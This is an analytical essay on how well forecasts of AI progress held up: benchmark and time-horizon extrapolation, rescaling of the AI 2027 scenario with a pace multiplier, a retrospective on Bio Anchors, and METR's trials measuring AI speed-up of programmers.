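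Changing to another benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. At that rate, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions.

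The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because errors cancelled out. The starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's test of o3, but the outcome was determined by Epoch AI's tests, which gave o3 at most about 19%. Someone who started from 24% and forecast 40% expected a rise of 16 points, while the rise on Epoch AI's measure was 22 points. The median also combines forecasts made before and after the announcement of o3. The earlier forecasts had a median below 24%, which was far too low, and the later ones were somewhat too high.

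The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure. The survey's $4.7 billion included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the survey's figure by the growth they expected, they expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, but it grew 4.8 times. Actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast. On a log scale, about half of that error came from the outdated figure and half from underestimating growth.

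Organisers also have to decide what to do when a measure disappears. The survey's median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that AI helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to annul this question because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Epoch AI lists the answer as yes, so annulling the question would have removed one of the survey's clearer misses.

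### Extrapolating in log-odds

A benchmark score can't keep rising by the same number of percentage points, because it can't exceed 100%. Scores usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. One proposed adjustment is to extend the trend in log-odds, the scale used earlier for recalibrating probabilities.

Suppose a score rises from 10% to 20% in a year. Its odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If the odds grow by the same factor each year, the next three scores are 36%, 56% and 74%, whereas adding 10 points a year gives 30%, 40% and 50%.

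In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says some of his own forecasts were too low because he missed this effect. His rule treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% equals one from 10% to 18.5%, so the two rules nearly agree at low scores.

The table applies both methods to scores that later results surpassed. The OSWorld trend runs from April to December 2024. The FrontierMath trend uses Epoch AI's scores and runs from o3's announcement to the end of 2025.

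| Forecast | Earlier scores | Same rise in points | Same rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 12.2%, 24.5% | 43% | 54% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, September 2026 | 18.7%, 40.7% | 57% | 61% | 94% |

Log-odds forecasts were more accurate both times but still much too low. They cut the error by about a third on OSWorld but by only a tenth on FrontierMath, where scores were near 50% and the two scales give similar forecasts. The FrontierMath forecast was wrong mainly because the score, in log-odds, rose almost four times as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

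A composite index can help forecast a single benchmark by using information from others. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the top score on Epoch AI's index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, which corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath. Extending FrontierMath's own trend to the same date gives 63% in percentage points and 67% in log-odds. Cotra then lowered her FrontierMath forecast to about 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. The top FrontierMath score had already reached 94% by September, so the index-based forecast was the closest and her adjustment made it slightly less accurate.

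Extrapolating in log-odds also requires a realistic maximum score. If faulty tests limit a benchmark to 84%, a score of 72% is 86% of the maximum, and the forecaster should extrapolate from the 86%. Some respondents to the 2025 survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the benchmark's estimated theoretical limit.

### Allowing for unreported scores

The best published score may be lower than what the best AI can do. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the top score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45%. The median forecast was 62%, which was 27 points above the figure given and 20 points too low. Adding the same 27 points to 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, which was 10 points too low.

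Respondents had tried to allow for unreported scores themselves, which made their forecasts worse. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark, so they lowered their forecasts of the best published score, but Anthropic published a score of 82%. Its test left out one of the 40 tasks, but including that task would have changed the score only to 80% or 82.5%.

Weak testing can also understate an AI's ability. An AI's score depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and on how much text it may produce. Epoch AI upgraded both for its own tests in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly. A forecaster who treated the whole rise as AI progress would overestimate the next year's gains, because part of the rise came from a one-time upgrade to the tests.

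A better scaffold doesn't always help, though. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued in April 2026 that METR was missing the best performance because it didn't test models inside commercial coding tools. A correction later added to the article said that METR had tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found no significant difference. It is therefore safer to adjust for a weak scaffold only when someone has tested the same model in a better one too.

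### Weighting the recent trend

Forecasters also have to choose how much of the past to extrapolate. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If a horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $m$ months it is

$$H_0 \times 2^{m/d}$$

Cotra later worked out what three versions of the trend implied for the end of 2026.

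| Period used | Doubling time | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Her January forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She had started from two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case the faster trend continued. Both faster trends in the table gave figures above her 80th percentile.

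The forecast soon looked too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours by February. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. She concluded that she should have used only the previous year's trend.

The revision amounts to a doubling every three and a half months from the new starting point of 12 hours. That starting point is very uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The same growth from the ends of that interval gives about 44 to 550 hours. Most of that range is above the January forecast, so raising the forecast was sensible, but the data could not support a figure as precise as 100 hours.

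Other forecasters made similar changes. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They did so partly because METR's new set of tasks produced a faster trend than the old set, so part of the correction came from a change in measurement.

The recent trend can also mislead in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra had also been too optimistic about almost every benchmark in the 2025 survey, so correcting her 2026 forecasts for her own record would have lowered them.

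Doubling times estimated from short periods are also noisy. In August 2025 Greenblatt estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days, while Cotra's later estimate for the full year was about 107 days. A five-hour time horizon would grow to 33 hours in a year at the first rate and 53 hours at the second.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel seems to have relied on the older trend. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The figure at the start was 1.5 hours.

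| Group | Median forecast | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A doubling time of four months would have given a year-end forecast of about 6.4 hours. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 6 hours.

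The panel's longer-range forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Even if the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in 2027. Experts may have expected the trend to slow, but it hadn't by May.

### When AI outgrows the test

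The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 came from a shortage of tasks it couldn't do. Rearranging METR's formula shows how quickly this problem grows. A model with a 50% horizon of $h$ solves a task of length $t$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and the hardest tasks are five that each take a person 16 hours.

| True horizon | Chance of solving one task | Chance of solving all five |
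|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 3% |
| 30 hours | 65% | 12% |
| 100 hours | 86% | 48% |
| 300 hours | 95% | 77% |

A model that solves all five probably has a horizon well above 16 hours, but the result is no evidence against a horizon of 300 or 3,000 hours. Cotra points out that this makes confidence intervals wider as a model approaches the top of METR's test. On an ordinary benchmark, the intervals get narrower near the top because a score of 95% leaves little room for error in the score, though models with similar scores may differ greatly in ability.

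METR's tasks were already close to this limit in February. Only 19 took longer than eight hours, and people had completed just five of those, so the times for the rest were estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six attempts and four of them every time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

An outcome recorded only as "above 16 hours" can confirm a forecast without showing how good it was. Cotra's January forecast gave roughly a 75% chance of a horizon above 16 hours, and someone whose median was 100 hours might have given 95%. Their Brier scores would be 0.06 and 0.003. Both scores are good, but the record can't show whether the true horizon was closer to 24 hours or 100.

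In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the limit matters only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. Marcus is right about the 80% horizon, which was about three hours in May. Forecasters can use it for a while, but if it doubled every four months, it would reach 16 hours in early 2027.

Measuring time horizons at higher success rates requires much better tests. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Faulty tasks would also distort the results more, since even a perfect AI could not reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

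Longer tasks raise the limit, but they are hard to time. Timing three people on a 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled work, so testers are likely to rely on estimates. Cotra also doubts that longer tasks are harder in the same way that shorter ones are. One person might need a month to build an online shop, but several people could each build a part of it in a few days. If AI can divide up long projects, its measured horizon could jump from days to years after only a modest gain in ability, and extending any past trend would miss the jump.

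### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Todd's October 2026 review compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
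| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

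The early-resolution error described earlier exaggerates the pattern a little, because no forecast for the end of 2026 could have been proved too high by October. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue may still prove too high. This error can't explain the result on FrontierMath, where the score was already three times his forecast, or the results on the 2025 questions, whose deadlines had passed.

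Three of the five questions concern mathematics or programming, so one surprise about AI reasoning could account for much of the table. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The ranking of the groups is not the same on every question, as superforecasters gave slightly higher forecasts than experts on the 80% time horizon.

Todd says he neglected log-odds and assumed that progress would partly return to its slower trend. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. His 6-hour forecast supports this, but it covers only one question.

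Todd also suggests a correction for company leaders' forecasts, which is to expect something in six to 18 months when they say it will happen in six. He derived this rule from the same 18 months that it describes, so no later results support it. The rule is also hard to disprove, because a prediction fits it whether it comes true on time or a year late.

The rule is also unclear for longer predictions. For a two-year prediction, adding up to a year gives two to three years, while multiplying by up to three gives two to six. A fair test would list leaders' dated predictions in advance, including those that attracted no attention, and compare how well adding and multiplying correct them.

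Even a correction that improves benchmark forecasts may not improve forecasts of ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. The surprises of early 2026 were good evidence for raising forecasts of METR's time horizon, but raising forecasts of real research work by the same factor would require separate evidence.

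### The survey for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026. The AI Futures Project, which helped to design it, closed it to new forecasts on 25 January. The results will depend on measurements up to 31 December, so forecasters who changed their methods after 2025 do not have a final score yet.

The question about time horizons may be hard to settle. The rules of a Manifold prediction market that copies it, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, allow a new set of METR tasks to replace the old one if the new set is a clear successor and its tasks are about as hard as old ones of the same length. The market's median forecast for the doubling time was between 3.5 and 4 months.

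METR released an updated test in November. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and AI is weaker at work that requires judgment. If the open-ended tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, using them would shorten the measured horizon and lengthen the doubling time. If the organisers keep the old tasks, they will have to estimate the doubling time from models that the test can no longer measure reliably.

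## Rescaling a scenario to the observed pace of AI progress

The AI Futures Project has tried to correct a whole scenario, rather than forecasts of a single quantity as in the previous section. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a story that gives dates for its events and follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. During 2027 the company goes from automating all its coding to building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task. The group compares the early parts of the story with real events and uses the result to adjust the later dates.

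### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, express the comparison as a *pace multiplier*, the observed speed of progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means that AI is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is progressing half as fast. If the scenario starts at date $T_0$ and puts an event at date $T$, a multiplier of $m$ moves the event to

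$$T' = T_0 + \frac{T-T_0}{m}$$

This only makes sense if events are following roughly the scenario's route, so the method checks that first.

For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, which gives a multiplier of 0.19. If everything moved at that pace, the coding automation that the scenario places at the start of 2027 would arrive in 2034, about nine years after April 2025. One benchmark is too little evidence to justify moving a forecast that far, especially when so many of its problems are faulty.

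Another way to get a multiplier is to divide the time the scenario took to reach a given level by the time reality took. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion two to three months after that, in June 2025, while OpenAI took six months to reach the same valuation. This gives a multiplier between a third and a half.

The AI Futures Project averages many such multipliers before moving any dates. The table applies the formula to three averages the project has used, starting from April 2025 (2025.25), and the results match the dates the project published.

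| Multiplier | Start of 2027 becomes | End of 2027 becomes | Published dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 | Mid-2027 (start only) |
| 0.60 | March 2028 | November 2029 | Early 2028 (start only) |

The result also depends on which date is rescaled. The formula in the table puts coding automation on 1 January 2027. To represent the scenario's speed, the group also uses runs of its forecasting model in which a slightly stronger milestone, a "superhuman coder", arrives in March 2027. At a multiplier of 0.75, 1 January moves to August 2027, while 1 March moves to late October.

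### What the gradings found

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace up to the end of 2025. They later added a note that by July, with more data, the figure looked more like 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

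The averages combine very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was well behind the prediction. *Compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI, grew mostly on schedule. The size of the largest training run may have been an exception, but the graders were very unsure because companies reveal so little about their training.

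The multiplier leaves out predictions without numbers, most of which Lifland and Kokotajlo judged to be on schedule. Some of these were easy, such as the scenario's account of how companies train their models, which they admit was already true when they published it. Others were wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the real gap between the top US companies was at most about two months. China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 in the scenario, but by August the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this.

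A multiplier below 1 doesn't show that the AI 2027 team's forecasts were biased, because most of the team expected slower progress than the scenario described. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median for when AI would begin explosive self-improvement had already moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 partly because he still thought it was the most likely single year. A delay from the start of 2027 to the start of 2028 implies a multiplier of 1.75/2.75, or 0.64. The 65% in the first grading is therefore close to what Kokotajlo's median already implied, and adjusting that median for the delay would have corrected for an error he hadn't made.

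### How the average changes the grade

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in the February grading were about compute. The AI Futures Project averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

| Method | Multiplier | Start of 2027 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest figure | 0.58 | April 2028 |
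| By category, highest figure | 0.66 | November 2027 |
| By prediction, mean | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| By prediction, median | 0.84 | May 2027 |

The same 15 results can therefore put coding automation anywhere within an 11-month range. Compute accounts for much of the difference. If the seven compute predictions averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75.

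The group prefers to average by category because it is less uncertain about how much compute companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. Another reason is that the seven compute predictions are related, so they provide less information than seven independent ones would. But averaging by category gives a category with one shaky estimate as much weight as a category with seven good ones.

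The result also depends on whether one averages the multipliers or the dates. Suppose one measure has a multiplier of 0.5 and another has a multiplier of 1. Their mean is 0.75, which puts coding automation in August 2027. Rescaling the date separately for each measure gives October 2028 and January 2027, which average to November 2027. If coding automation needs both kinds of progress, the slower one sets the date, October 2028. Choosing between these answers requires a view of how the measures contribute to coding automation.

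### Which curve counts as the prediction

The time horizon has two multipliers because its growth can be compared with two curves. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as a typical curve from the group's April 2025 model, chosen from the curves that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. It was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph the group originally shared, which differed because of an error. If the whole scenario were rescaled by the first multiplier, coding automation would arrive in December 2026. With the second, it would arrive in November 2027.

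The model's curve is better evidence of what the authors meant the scenario to imply, so it is the right one for judging their method. The case for using the graph is that readers saw it, and they could not have held the authors to a curve they hadn't been shown. Lifland and Kokotajlo report both figures, so readers can choose. Resolution rules written in April 2025 would have settled which curve to use before anyone knew which did better.

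The same problem could return in the grading for 2026. The model's curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. For the same scenario, the curve from the group's newer model reaches about a working year, or 2,000 hours. METR measured about three hours in May. Doubling every four months from there would give only 12 hours by the end of the year, a tenth of the lower prediction. But on such a steep curve, a tenfold shortfall may be a delay of only a few months, so the multiplier could still look good.

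The multiplier depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of curve. Replacing METR's tasks with the real OpenAI tasks that Naam examined would lower it, because those tasks lengthened far more slowly than *AI 2027* projected.

### A wrong starting point

*AI 2027* also predicted that uplift in AI companies' software research would reach 1.9 by the end of 2026. Uplift was far behind schedule in both gradings, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025, when the scenario began. Their revised estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

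For example, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 during 2025, and the authors now think it rose from 1.0 to 1.2 (these figures are invented). The multiplier is 0 if we measure progress from the original starting value of 1.2, since uplift only reached 1.2 by the end of the year, but 1 if we measure from the revised value of 1.0, since uplift then rose by the predicted 0.2.

Neither figure describes the situation well. Uplift was nine months behind the scenario at the end of 2025, but it was rising as fast as predicted. If it kept doing so, every later date would slip by nine months, and coding automation would move from January to October 2027. The formula can't represent a fixed delay, because a multiplier of 0 gives a date that never comes and a multiplier of 1 gives no delay. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that "pace" describes uplift less naturally than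 it describes the other measures. Uplift is also hard to observe, so this multiplier compares one of the authors' estimates with another.

### Changing the predictions after seeing the results

The August grading used a different set of predictions from February's. The AI Futures Project removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions because they were old. It also left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's compute because it lacked data, and began to estimate uplift from public and internal AI models separately.

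Removing predictions can raise the mean multiplier even if AI progress has not changed. For example, if four measures have multipliers of 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their mean is 0.65, but removing the first raises it to 0.80. The real set no longer includes its SWE-bench prediction, which had one of the lowest multipliers, or several compute predictions that were mostly on schedule, so the removals could have raised or lowered the mean.

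The group had a good reason to change the set of predictions, because a benchmark prediction for mid-2025 can't provide new information in August 2026, and keeping it would count the same miss in every later grading. Some of the increase was probably real, since in April Kokotajlo and colleagues had already moved their forecasts of coding automation earlier by more than a year. But the set changed along with the data, so the rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't measure how much AI sped up.

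Statistical agencies face the same difficulty when they change the basket of goods in a price index, so they calculate the index with both baskets for an overlapping period. The AI Futures Project could similarly grade the end of 2025 with the August set. If the result were 65%, the whole increase would come from newer data, but if it were 75%, much of the increase would come from the change of set. The group publishes its estimates in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can also try this.

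The authors also came to doubt their measure of public concern about AI, which produced their largest error because the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They think AI is much more prominent than a year ago and wonder if another measure would have shown it. They may be right, but respondents to the 2025 survey also expected more public attention to AI than there was. People tend to look for faults in the measures that make their forecasts look bad. Revenue made *AI 2027* look good, but it has faults too. The authors note elsewhere in the August update that revenue can grow for reasons other than better AI, such as a company using more of its compute to serve customers.

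Public concern arguably never belonged in the average, since AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. That would have been a sound reason to exclude it in April 2025. Excluding it after it has become the largest error raises the grade, however sound the reason, so a grader who does this should publish the average with and without it.

### Whether one multiplier fits every stage

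The formula stretches every later stage by the same proportion. At a multiplier of 0.65, the year that OpenBrain takes to get from coding automation to superintelligence becomes about 18 months. Yet all the graded predictions concern the period before coding automation. A more general formula gives each stage its own multiplier:

$$T' = T_0 + \frac{T_c-T_0}{m_1} + \frac{T-T_c}{m_2}$$

where $T_c$ is the scenario's date for coding automation. If $m_1$ is 0.75, coding automation comes in August 2027. Superintelligence then follows in April 2028 if $m_2$ is 1.5, in December 2028 if it is also 0.75, and in August 2029 if it is 0.5. No data from the first stage can measure $m_2$, so using one multiplier for both is an assumption.

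The second stage could be relatively slow because companies can't keep increasing their compute and staff at recent rates. When Lifland and Kokotajlo used their forecasting model to account for this, the period from coding automation to superintelligence moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. The second stage could also be relatively fast. The model leaves out AI's help with designing better chips, and if coding automation arrives late, companies will have built more data centres by then.

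The authors did not apply a single multiplier to both stages in their own forecasts. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, which implies an $m_1$ below 0.5. But he expected superintelligence about a year later, as in the scenario, so his $m_2$ was about 1. Lifland expected the second stage to take about two years, which gives an $m_2$ of 0.5.

Even within the first stage, the pace seems to have changed. Suppose the multiplier since April 2025 was 0.65 at the end of 2025 and 0.75 in the middle of 2026, for the same set of predictions. AI would have covered 0.65 × 0.75 years = 0.49 years of the scenario by the first date and 0.75 × 1.25 years = 0.94 years by the second. It would therefore have covered 0.45 years of the scenario in six months, a multiplier of 0.90. If the recent pace continued, coding automation would come in late May 2027, about two months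 earlier than the overall average implies. The difference would grow to five months by the end of the scenario.

Forecasters who use the recent pace respond sooner to a real change, but they also rely on less data. In this example, an error of 0.05 in the mid-2026 multiplier would change the half-year multiplier by 0.125. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which put AI's acceleration of AI research five months ahead of the scenario.

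The rescaled date had little influence on the August forecasts. It led Kokotajlo to move his date for an *Automated Coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, one month earlier. The median forecasts were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, all later than the rescaled date of mid-2027. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that three other methods gave him similar dates to the rescaled scenario. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three methods and helped write the scenario. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

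### Checking the inputs of Bio Anchors

Another way to check a forecast is to compare each of its assumptions with what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) does this for Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when companies could train *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across all kinds of mental work. Cotra made five guesses at how much compute this would take, based on comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then took a weighted average of those guesses and estimated how fast *effective compute*, which also counts improvements in training methods, was growing towards it. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

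Most informed guesses now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so the retrospective treats Cotra's date as about 20 years too late. Because AGI hasn't arrived, this judgment can only compare Cotra's forecast with other forecasts. The forecast's inputs, however, can be checked against several years of data. The retrospective takes that data from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's estimates.

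| Input | How the forecast fared |
|---|---|
| Spending on compute | Close |
| Price of compute | Close |
| Length of training runs | Left out |
| Efficiency of training methods | 30% improvement a year forecast, 200% observed |

By these estimates, real compute grew 3.6 times a year and efficiency 3 times, so effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year, calculated from the unrounded figures. If efficiency had grown only 1.3 times a year, effective compute would have grown 4.7 times. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the best model of 2020. At constant growth, reaching that level would take about 12 years at the faster rate and about 18 at the slower one. An error in the efficiency estimate matters even more if spending slows down later, because progress then depends mostly on efficiency.

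Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities of a transformative AI. This adjustment went the wrong way, though the reasoning was sensible. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system had become easy. On a log scale, the paper's rate was about half the observed rate, and Cotra's lowered rate was about a quarter of it. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this input and that others might reasonably adjust it in the other direction.

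A pace multiplier would have revealed the error but not its cause. If the efficiency assumption had been the only mistake, the multiplier for effective compute would be $\ln 10.7/\ln 4.7$, or about 1.5. Applying it to a forecast of 2053 gives the early 2040s. Checking the inputs shows which assumption to replace, and that the spending and price forecasts should stay the same. It also helps to evaluate proposed corrections. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But that speed-up had barely begun by the time of the retrospective, so leaving it out can't explain why AI had already progressed faster than Cotra forecast.

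The method can't check the five guesses at how much compute AGI needs. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than Cotra's average, AGI would take about three years longer at the observed growth rate, which would offset part of her error on efficiency. Similarly, the graders judged *AI 2027*'s predictions about compute to be mostly on schedule, but its main uncertainty is what AI will be able to do with that compute.

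## Measuring how much AI speeds up software work

The graders of *AI 2027* could only estimate uplift, but METR's two trials measured it directly among working programmers. The result still depends on which tasks count as the programmers' work, and on whether uplift is measured as time saved or as the value of what they produce.

### The early-2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues paid the 16 programmers in the first trial $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, which they had already worked on for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it not allowed.

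The programmers wrote down the tasks before the coin flips, so using AI could not change which tasks were in the study. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. Those numbers can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes longer programs or people split their work into smaller pieces.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
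| Programmers' belief after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Prediction by 34 economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Prediction by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) | 0.84 |

The programmers hardly changed their estimates of AI's effect after doing the work. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long, but they were wrong about the difference AI made. They did each task only once, so they never saw how long the same task took with and without AI, which would have corrected them.

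The experts could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction. The payment fell with the squared error but couldn't go below zero, so experts could ignore the risk of a very large miss. This means the payment wasn't a proper scoring rule, but that flaw is unlikely to explain why both groups were wrong by almost 60 percentage points.

The record has weaknesses too. The programmers reported their own times, but those who believed AI was helping would probably have reported too little time with it, which would hide a slowdown. The tasks done with AI also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts. They took 34% longer on average than the tasks done without AI, or 19% longer after adjusting for difficulty.

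Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. For example, the programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about how AI affects beginners or people starting a new project.

The programmers may also have produced more in the extra time. Kwa reports that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. Some of those lines may have been useful and others padding. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that it measured only time savings, one aspect of productivity. All four estimates in the table were too optimistic about time, but the trial can't show whether they were too optimistic about the value of the work.

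### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. AI saved returning programmers an estimated 18% of their time, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The estimated saving for new recruits was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

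METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger than measured. Some people who didn't want to work without AI didn't join the study, probably in part because the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks from the study. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

To see how withheld tasks lower the estimate, suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40.

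| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 200 | 140 | 30% |
| The 60, and half of the 40 | 160 | 124 | 22.5% |
| Only the 60 | 120 | 108 | 10% |

The trial's estimate is correct for the submitted tasks in every row, but it is correct for all the programmer's work only in the first row.

Some programmers also dropped tasks after the coin flip, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. This can distort the result even more. Suppose half of all tasks take two hours either way, while the other half take 10 hours without AI and four with it. AI then cuts the average from six hours to three. If people drop every long task assigned to be done without AI, the average without AI falls to two hours, and AI seems to make tasks take 50% longer. Adjusting for forecast difficulty, as in the first trial, would prevent this reversal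 but would still show no saving, because only the short tasks would be left to compare.

Time had also become harder to record. Programmers often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If they recorded the same hour under both tasks, AI looked slower than it was.

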